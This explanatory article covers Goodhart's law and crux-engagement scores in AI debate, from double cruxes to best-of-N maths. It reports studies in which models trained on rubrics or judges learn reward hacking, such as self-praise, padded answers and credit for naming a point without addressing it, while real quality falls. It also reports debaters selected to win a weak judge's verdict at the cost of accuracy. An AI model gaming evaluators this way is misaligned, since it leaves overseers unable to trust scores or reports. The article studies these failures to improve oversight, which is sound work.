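# Goodhart's law and scores for crux engagement in AI debate

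## What a crux is and how engagement with it is scored

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers can train the debaters by rewarding the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method assumes lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater arguing for the true answer has an advantage, and the verdict will tend to be right even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

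On many questions, nobody can tell whether a debate's verdict was right. An evaluator can instead score how well each debater dealt with the crux, the belief that the disagreement depends on. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the evaluator cares about. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. A crux engagement score may therefore become less useful when developers train or select debaters to raise it.

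### From verdicts to arguments

Most debate experiments use questions with a known answer so that experimenters can compute judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer. They can do this even when the public disagrees about the answer. For example, the debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) are about disputed COVID-19 and climate claims, and the judge's verdicts are checked against answers based on scientific evidence.

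A contested question here is one on which informed people disagree and no accepted answer exists. Carro and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each of four models gave a stable opinion when the question was reworded. With no accepted answers, they could not compute judge accuracy, but they recorded who won and separately asked another model which arguments were better. Debaters won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand, but the second model rated their arguments for the other side more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. Both results come from model judges, so neither is obviously the right one, but they show that winning and arguing well are different quantities even when the same kind of judge assesses both.

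Agreement between the debaters is no more reliable as a guide. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that models can reach consensus because one dominates, or because they are sycophantic and give way without a reason. They conclude that an evaluator has to look at how the models argue as well as at the result.

That advice helps only if people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) defend this claim in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, using utilitarianism as an example. Philosophers have not settled whether it is the best moral theory, but they can see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases and serious for someone who defends it without that limit. Philosophy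 textbooks concentrate on arguments because both sides of an unsettled dispute often agree that an argument is important. Their raters also gave the claim some direct support. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong an objection was while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

The idea of scoring engagement with a crux draws on a technique for conversations between people. In *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien (2017) described how two people who disagree can find out what their disagreement depends on. He wrote the piece for the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

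An invented case, which recurs in later sections, makes the definitions concrete. A city is deciding whether to make its buses free. Call the statement that it should A. A supporter accepts A and an opponent rejects it. Let B be the statement that free fares would draw people out of cars. In the strict, all-or-nothing version that *Double Crux* sets out, B is a double crux if it meets these conditions:

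- The supporter believes B and the opponent believes that B is false.
- If the supporter learned that B was false, that alone would be enough to make the supporter give up A.
- If the opponent learned that B was true, that alone would be enough to make the opponent accept A.

A statement that meets only the second condition is a crux for the supporter, and one that meets only the third is a crux for the opponent. Once the two have found a double crux, both accept that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. Sabien counts this as progress before anybody has settled B, because they now agree on what evidence would decide the matter. He prefers a B that is more concrete than A and easier to investigate. If B is still too vague, they look for a further statement that B depends on.

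Few people's beliefs are this simple. The supporter might stop supporting free fares if they failed to reduce traffic or if the city could not pay for them. Each of these is a crux, so B alone no longer guarantees A. Sabien allows for looser structures, such as a person with eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough.

The graded version deals with this better. In the handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien asks only for a disputed statement with "the potential to influence" what either person thinks of A. He also counts it as a disagreement when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other 90%. A crux is then a belief that, if changed, would greatly change one's view of the main question, and a belief can be more or less of a crux.

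Suppose both people would give A a probability of 0.9 if free fares drew people out of cars (B), and 0.2 if they did not. The supporter thinks B is 80% likely, so her probability for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The opponent thinks B is 20% likely, so his is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Their disagreement about A comes entirely from B, and settling B would bring them to the same probability. If settling whether free fares speed up boarding would move the supporter only from 0.76 to 0.78, that point is not a crux, however heatedly the two discuss it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by measuring how far a prediction market's estimate for the main question moves when the answer to a proposed crux becomes known.

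Both versions describe people who report their own beliefs honestly. An AI debater usually argues for an assigned side and may hold no belief that its opponent could overturn, so in debate the crux has to belong to the question or to the arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux from the text alone, as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion extracted from the mismatch between two arguments. This definition is easy to apply to a transcript, but it drops the requirement that settling the point would change anybody's mind. A premise that two debaters dispute at length can therefore count as a crux even if settling it would not sway any informed reader.

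Sabien also explains why the crux tends to disappear when people argue to win. They have a reason to hide the belief their case depends on, for instance among eleven supporting points, so that their opponent wastes effort on the others. AI debaters trained only on verdicts have the same incentive. Directly rewarding engagement with the crux is a natural remedy to try.

In the free-bus debate, honest engagement might look like this. The No debater, who opposes free fares, answers the claim that they would draw people out of cars: "When the neighbouring town scrapped its fares, bus trips rose by a third, but traffic counts on the main road did not change. Most of the new riders had walked or cycled before. Drivers there had chosen the car for its speed, and a free bus is no faster." The Yes debater, who supports free fares, replies: "That town's buses came twice an hour. Ours come every eight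 minutes in the centre, where a third of car trips start and end beside a bus route, so price matters to more drivers here. On the outer routes, where buses are as infrequent as theirs, free fares would probably persuade few drivers to switch."

The No debater offers evidence that, if true, would lower a reader's confidence in the crux, and a mechanism that explains it. The Yes debater gives a reason why the evidence only partly applies to this case, and concedes the part that does. Neither has settled the crux, but a reader now knows that much depends on how often the buses run.

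### Three steps to a score

A crux-engagement score is a number, computed from the transcript, that is meant to measure how far a debater addresses the crux. To compute it, a scorer identifies the crux, finds the passages in which the debater addresses it, and grades each passage against the crux. The score is the sum, average or maximum of these grades, depending on the design. Each step can go wrong on its own, and an error in identifying the crux carries through to the other two steps.

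**Identifying the crux.** An evaluator can fix the crux before the debate, let the debaters name it, or have a model extract it from the finished arguments. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict the cruxes from the question alone, using forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 world events. The model named the cruxes in advance, then produced many independent forecasts for each event, which the researchers compared in pairs to find the factual points on which they differed. The two lists of cruxes overlapped less than they would have if the cruxes had been randomly shuffled between them. Before one game, for example, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws were decisive, while its forecasts actually differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. This is evidence against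 taking the crux from the question alone, though it may not carry over to a dispute about bus fares, because forecasts depend on checkable facts and these cruxes came from one model's own reasoning.

Some evidence supports extracting the crux from the arguments. In Jiang and colleagues' protocol, two models that disagree about an exam question read each other's arguments and name the crux, then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after reading these discussions, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. But the models could also change sides, which ordinary debaters cannot, so the result does not show how much naming the crux helped.

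**Finding the passages.** Debaters rarely deal with a crux in one place. *Conch* (2025) presents a tool that helps debate experts trace each clash point, and the smaller disagreements inside it, through a transcript. In a Chinese competition debate about choosing a university course for its job prospects, the tool showed one clash point moving through three smaller disagreements: first the method of choosing, then the tools for guidance, and in the last six sessions the steps of the decision. The expert using the tool judged that an advantage on the third would settle the whole clash point. A scorer that looked only for the opening wording of the dispute would have missed that part. The same thing happens on a small scale in the free-bus exchange, when the argument moves from fares to how often buses run.

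The easiest grade to compute is word overlap, the share of the crux's content words that recur in the passage. The content words in "free fares would draw people out of cars" are free, fares, draw, people and cars. The No debater's answer contains two of these five, or three if "car" counts as "cars". Word overlap measures only shared vocabulary, so the answer gets a middling grade even though every sentence in it bears on the crux.

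Another approach is to count rebuttals. A person or a program splits the transcript into claims, marks which passages attack which of the opponent's claims, and counts the attacks on claims about the crux. Each debater in the exchange gets credit for one rebuttal, but the Yes debater's concession about the outer routes, arguably the most informative sentence in the exchange, isn't counted. The count also doesn't measure whether a rebuttal is any good.

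The approach that comes closest to reading for meaning uses a model judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) contains a typical example. The model, prompted to act as an expert debate judge, reads the full dialogue and gives one side a mark from 1 to 5 in each of six categories: written clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A side needs 27 of the 30 possible marks to pass. Responsiveness is the category closest to engagement, but it carries little weight, since a side with full marks in the other five categories passes with only 2 out of 5 for responsiveness. A side can also earn marks for responsiveness with replies that don't concern the crux. To score crux engagement, a rubric would have to name the crux and have the judge assess how the passage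 affects it.

### The LMCA dataset

The closest existing instrument is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built. Each item consists of a position (a short text arguing for something), a critique of it, and expert ratings of the critique. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Cooper and colleagues took some positions from books, magazines, blogs and students' coursework, and wrote others themselves or with models. The 2025 paper describes 442 positions with 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgment, though others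 checked part of it.

Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique argues |
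| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to an argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength and adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding |

Centrality roughly measures how much of a crux the attacked claim is for the position. A rating of 1 means that the position would collapse without the claim, as in Sabien's strict version of a crux. Lower ratings correspond to the graded version. In the rubric's example, a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either is sufficient for Z, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength measures the critique's effect on the claim it attacks.

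One pair of critiques shows why centrality and strength have to go together. The position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both critiques open with the same sentence, which denies that the argument gets from "is" to "ought". One mistakenly adds that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The other locates the "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and explains why. Word overlap could hardly have distinguished the two critiques. Three raters gave both a centrality of 1, but for strength they gave the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.1, and all gave the sound one 1.

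Despite such clear cases, Cooper and colleagues compare a model's ratings with human ones only on the product of centrality and strength, because critiques seldom state exactly what they are attacking. Suppose a critic writes that free buses are unacceptable because they would put ticket inspectors out of work. Suppose also that the job losses are real but matter little to the decision. If the target is the whole policy, the critique has a centrality of 1 and a strength of perhaps 0.1. If the target is the narrower claim that nobody would lose a job, centrality is 0.1 and strength is 1. Two careful raters could choose different targets without disagreeing about anything of substance. The product is 0.1 either way, which means that the critique should lower by a tenth the confidence of a reader who had found the position convincing.

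To test how subjective the ratings are, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, two others scored part of the set, and the group then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. The most common causes of disagreement were different readings of what a position or critique meant and different views of how much detail a refutation needs. The authors conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity a good deal without removing it. In the 2026 work, they also had a model rate new critiques using the rubric and a few rated examples, and they call the results fairly accurate. A crux-engagement score would need this kind of automatic grading.

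LMCA still falls short of such a score in some respects. Its critiques address a fixed text and nobody replies to them, whereas debaters have to respond to each other. Its raters also judge how central each attack is without naming the crux as a separate step. This avoids committing to a single crux but leaves the evaluator without one to show the debaters.

### Scores for whole debates

Pitre and colleagues measure something they call engagement across a whole discussion, and their formula shows how much can hang on a definition. In each round t, every agent a states a stance x on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and a model judge gives the agent's reasoning a quality q between 0 and 1. With A agents and T rounds,

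Engagement = 1 / (A(T − 1)) × Σₐ Σₜ q(a, t) · |x(a, t) − x(a, t − 1)|,

where t runs from 2 to T. An agent that moves from 2 to 1 with reasoning of quality 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sum. A companion measure, responsiveness, checks whether an agent moved closer to the average stance that the other agents held in the previous round, again weighting the move by the quality of the reasoning.

Both measures score changes of mind. They suit their original setting, where agents playing city-planning stakeholders or political figures try to reach a shared position. In a debate with fixed sides, x never changes, so engagement is zero whatever the debaters write. The Yes debater's concession about the outer routes would score zero because the debater still supports free buses. Neither measure takes cruxes into account, so a well-argued change of mind on a side issue counts in full.

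The measures did fairly well in their own setting. Three annotators compared 60 pairs of debates in each of two domains and chose the debate with the better deliberation from each pair. Engagement scores matched their choices in 61% to 68% of cases and responsiveness scores in 67% to 73%, compared with 56% to 63% for a model judge's single score and 50% for chance. Part of this agreement may reflect a shared definition of good debate, because the annotators were told to consider engagement and responsiveness, among other things.

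These studies score finished debates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, also trained debaters on a debate-quality score. Their score, InspireScore, averages ratings for emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement, relevance to the topic, factual accuracy and logical validity. They first used examples from GPT-4o to teach four small open models to write out their reasoning. They then applied direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the one with the higher score. Finally, they let the models search the web during debates. The score of one model, LLaMA-8B, rose from 0.393 to 0.732.

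People outside the training loop also rated the debates, which matters because a rise in the score used for training proves little by itself. Their average rating for LLaMA-8B on the same six dimensions rose from 0.383 to 0.737, almost the same gain as in the training score, and the other three models also improved clearly. The two measures agree less in places. For the DeepSeek model, factual accuracy rose from 0.706 to 0.820 on InspireScore but only from 0.797 to 0.813 in the human ratings.

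This result is limited evidence about optimization for two reasons. First, most of the improvement came from other parts of the package. LLaMA-8B reached 0.649 with the worked examples and web search alone, so training on the score itself added only about 0.08. Second, none of the six dimensions measures whether a debater answered the opponent, let alone on the crux. The human raters confirmed that the debates became clearer, better organized and more accurate, but they did not rate whether the debaters addressed the point in dispute.

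As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained debaters on a crux-engagement score, so there is no direct evidence of what such training does. The closest evidence comes from debaters trained to win a judge's verdict and models trained to satisfy rubrics on other tasks.

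## How optimizing a score separates it from its purpose

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known version, about measures that become targets, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

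For crux engagement, the regularity is that high-scoring passages usually address the crux. An evaluator can test this by comparing scores with careful human readings of ordinary debates. Once developers favour high-scoring outputs, the debaters produce different text, and the earlier comparison may not hold for it. How much the score then diverges from actual engagement depends on how strongly selection or training favours higher scores and on what kind of error the score contains.

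### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an inexact measure. If a score equals the goal plus some error, picking the highest score means picking partly for error. Among twenty answers about free buses, the top-scoring one is probably good, but the judge has probably also overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable.

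In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings track storm damage in ordinary weather but not in a gale. A passage that mentions the crux three times may well deal with it more fully than one that mentions it once, but we shouldn't expect thirty mentions to indicate an even fuller treatment.

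Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what connects it to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Debaters who engage well often quote the opponent's claim before answering it, so quotation may predict engagement. Telling debaters to quote more would then raise a score based on quotation without adding any reasons to their answers.

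Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A debater trained to win may likewise steer the exchange towards points that earn engagement credit and away from the weak part of its case.

### Quality, bias and noise

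A simple model shows how much of a higher score is real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the credit the judge gives for things other than quality, such as a confident tone. Noise is random error in the evaluation. Averaging the judge's scores over several readings of the same answer reduces noise but not bias, because a judge that favors confident prose will favor it on every reading. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where training raises average bias while average quality stays level or falls.

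Now suppose a developer samples 20 answers from one debater and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection with N = 20. Assume that quality and bias vary independently from answer to answer, that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that repeated readings have removed the noise. The expected gain over a random answer follows in three steps:

- The variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
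- The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer therefore scores 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64 above average.
- Quality supplies half of the variance in the score, so it supplies half of the gain, which is 1.32. The other 1.32 is bias.

If the bias has four times the variance, the score has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The chosen answer now scores 4.18 above average, but only a fifth of that, or 0.84, comes from quality. Quality has risen less than before, but a developer who saw only the higher scores would think the second judge had produced the better debater.

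*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the rule used in the last step, that the gain divides in proportion to the variances. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same rule for a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. The rule is also the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait will improve when a farmer breeds from the animals that measure best.

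The same calculation gives the gains for other values of N:

| N | Score gain, equal variances | Quality gain, equal variances | Score gain, fourfold bias variance | Quality gain, fourfold bias variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.60 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 4.18 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Under these assumptions, the chosen answer keeps getting better on average as the developer selects from more samples, though each further gain requires many more of them. The developer also overestimates the improvement by a growing amount. A second judge whose errors are independent of the first's would reveal the overestimate, because the chosen answer would gain only 1.32 or 0.84 on that judge's scale.

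### When quality falls

Gao and colleagues found that quality can also go down. Human ratings at the necessary scale cost too much, so they let one large reward model, a model that predicts which answer people would prefer, stand in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then selected or trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the formula

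R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model's, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. At small d the first term dominates and quality rises. At larger d the second term outweighs it. The researchers fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce such a decline, as the table shows. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model learns to score them higher and continues to do so after extra length stops helping.

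*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses another way for quality to fall, which needs only normal distributions but two kinds of answer. Right answers score higher on average, while the scores of wrong answers vary more. Transferred to debate, suppose that answers which really engage with the crux average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Evasive answers average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, because the judge usually notices the evasion but is sometimes badly wrong. If the best answer of each kind lies z standard deviations above its average, the best engaged answer scores 6 + z and the best evasive one 4 + 2z. They are level at z = 2, which takes about 27 answers of each kind. With much larger samples, the winner is more and more often evasive. The paper's approximate formula for the crossover,

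N* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

gives only about 7 here, because the approximation behind it is accurate only for large N.

The chance of extreme errors matters more generally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks very slowly towards zero. If errors follow a power law, in which enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, this correlation can become negative.

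They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and goal across all candidates is 0.9, it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than about half of them. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. Best-of-20 keeps roughly the top 5%, which requires a correlation of about 0.999. The LMCA raters, who could not settle all their disagreements, are unlikely to agree with one another that closely. If a judge's worst mistakes are modest, however, one can be much more selective.

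A score can also be accurate almost everywhere and still fail under selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) took an accurate score and corrupted only its top end, giving better responses there lower scores. Best-of-N became more likely to pick one of these misjudged responses as N grew. The corruption would barely have changed the score's average accuracy.

An evaluator can check for this directly by sampling 100 answers per question, ranking them by crux-engagement score and having people rate them all. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the quality that best-of-N delivers depends only on the average quality of the answers at each rank of the score, so this one pool gives an estimate of the expected quality for every N up to 100. Stretching or compressing the scores therefore cannot help as long as the ranking stays the same.

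### How reinforcement learning differs from selection

Rare tricks are more dangerous under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N selection, because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it can return only what the original model already writes. If one in 1,000 of a debater's answers uses a trick that fools the judge, a batch of 20 contains such an answer only 2% of the time. In reinforcement learning, a single such answer gets a high reward, so the trick becomes a little more common in the next batch, is rewarded more there, and can end up in almost every answer.

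Best-of-N selection can also shift a model's outputs only so far. Researchers measure the shift as KL divergence, which is zero when two models produce the same outputs equally often and grows as they differ more. For best-of-N, it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 2.05 for N = 20. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing limited it.

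Even so, selecting for a score is a useful test before training on it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the large reward model's score against the smaller model's score, the curves for selection and reinforcement learning looked similar. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak in quality. It needed much more KL divergence to reach that peak, so they advise against comparing the two methods on that measure.

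Wang, Hao and colleagues show how a model learns a judge's bias during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. One judge gave a rubric score, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected one chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a set format. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The self-praise run on the medical questions ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

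Exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps, and sooner where the feature already tended to accompany good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely to succeed, and the model was exploiting the bonus by about step 116. Self-praising answers were less likely to succeed, and exploitation began only around step 478. This matters for crux engagement because nearly every answer that deals with the crux also names it. If a judge gives too much credit for naming the crux, the model is likely to learn early in training to name it without dealing with it.

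### Selecting debaters for the judge's verdict

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested selection in debate itself. In its experiments, a proposer model wrote a solution to a problem, a critic model argued that it was wrong, and in some versions the proposer replied. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution was correct, and the researchers treated this estimate as the proposer's win rate. They used problems with checkable answers so that they could compare the win rate with the proposer's accuracy.

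The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, proofs in the formal language Lean from miniF2F, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts. They repeated the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with two other open models as judges.

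Their method, nested best-of-N, applies pressure to each side separately:

- For every question, the proposer writes 50 solutions, the critic writes 50 critiques of each, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scores every resulting exchange.
- For each solution, the researchers compute the win rate it would have if the critic sampled m critiques and used the one that lowered the judge's score most.
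- They then compute how often the chosen solution would be correct if the proposer sampled n solutions and submitted the one with the highest win rate.

Raising n puts more pressure on the proposer, and raising m puts more on the critic. Because all the results come from one pool of texts, the researchers can vary both without generating new texts. Building the pool takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

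Without a critic, selection on LiveCodeBench produced the pattern that Goodhart's law predicts. As n went from 1 to 20, the proposer's win rate with the judge rose while its accuracy, the share of its programs that worked, fell. On ARC-AGI-1, however, the same judge and the same selection pressure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Whether selection helps therefore depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes on a given task.

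Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs, and on LiveCodeBench selection no longer reduced accuracy. Because the critique might help just by adding computation, the researchers also tested the proposer without a critic, giving it a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

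Optimizing the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy, averaged over the questions, as using the critic without selection. Arcadia Alignment reports this as a null result but does not conclude that stronger critics are useless, since sampling noise could hide a small effect and harder questions might reveal one. A follow-up analysis suggests that the extra critiques help mainly because averaging over many of them gives a steadier score. Picking the most damaging one added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

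Results for individual questions help explain this. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting for damaging critiques helped, because the strongest critiques included a worked numerical counterexample that the weaker ones lacked. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find a working counterexample, and selection lowered accuracy.

A critic might protect a crux-engagement score less well than it protected accuracy in these experiments, because a counterexample proves to even a weak judge that a program is wrong, while no critique can prove that the case for free buses is wrong. The experiments also leave out what a debater would learn across questions. Arcadia Alignment warns that reinforcement learning could favour tricks that work on the judge whatever the topic, and selection within a single question cannot reveal them.

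### Training a model on a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on thousands of questions in medicine and thousands in science. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a model judge marked as met. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

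The researchers ran the training in each field once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics but was not used in the training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with it on 92.1% in both fields.

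To see what the model was learning, the researchers tested it on 300 questions every 25 training steps and compared its answers with those from the previous test. They took the criteria that the judge credited only in the newer answers and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
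| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel was rejecting about two thirds of the new credits. The model's reward from that judge was still rising, but its panel score had peaked at 0.379 around step 250 and fallen to 0.360 by step 450. Its score on HealthBench, which neither the judge nor the panel graded, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept improving until late in training and then held roughly steady. Larger versions of the model, with twice and more than four times as many parameters, showed the same rise in rejected credits under the weak judge, so the small model's limited ability does not explain the rise.

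The 83% agreement rate before training was a poor predictor of what happened during training. The judge was wrong on only a minority of ordinary answers, but training could exploit those mistakes. Validating a crux-engagement judge only on ordinary debates could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

The panel's judgments are also open to question. On answers that medical and scientific experts had graded, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The weak judge matched the experts less well, which supports the contrast between the two judges.

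Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs by the kind of mistake. A model wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case and a second model classified it. The shares were similar in size:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the judge accepts some of them. If a rubric for the free-bus debate asked for a reason and evidence, the judge might give credit for the reason alone.
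- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The judge fills in something that the answer never states. A debater writes that free fares "would obviously change behaviour", and the judge supplies the missing explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic. A paragraph about congestion earns credit under a criterion about whether drivers would switch to buses.

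The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. Stronger judges seem to make the same kinds of mistake less often. All three kinds would matter for crux engagement, because each lets a debater earn credit for a reason it has only partly given.

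The researchers also tested a warning signal that needs no panel. They had the model write answers while seeing the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could stop training when the gap is smallest, whereas the weak judge's own reward gave no reason to stop.

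### Judge error and design error

A second comparison in the same study showed that an accurate judge solves only part of the problem. For the medical run with the strong judge, the study compared the trained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the base model, the version before training. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

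Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what to avoid, including false statements, made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. Its answers also became nearly three times as long.

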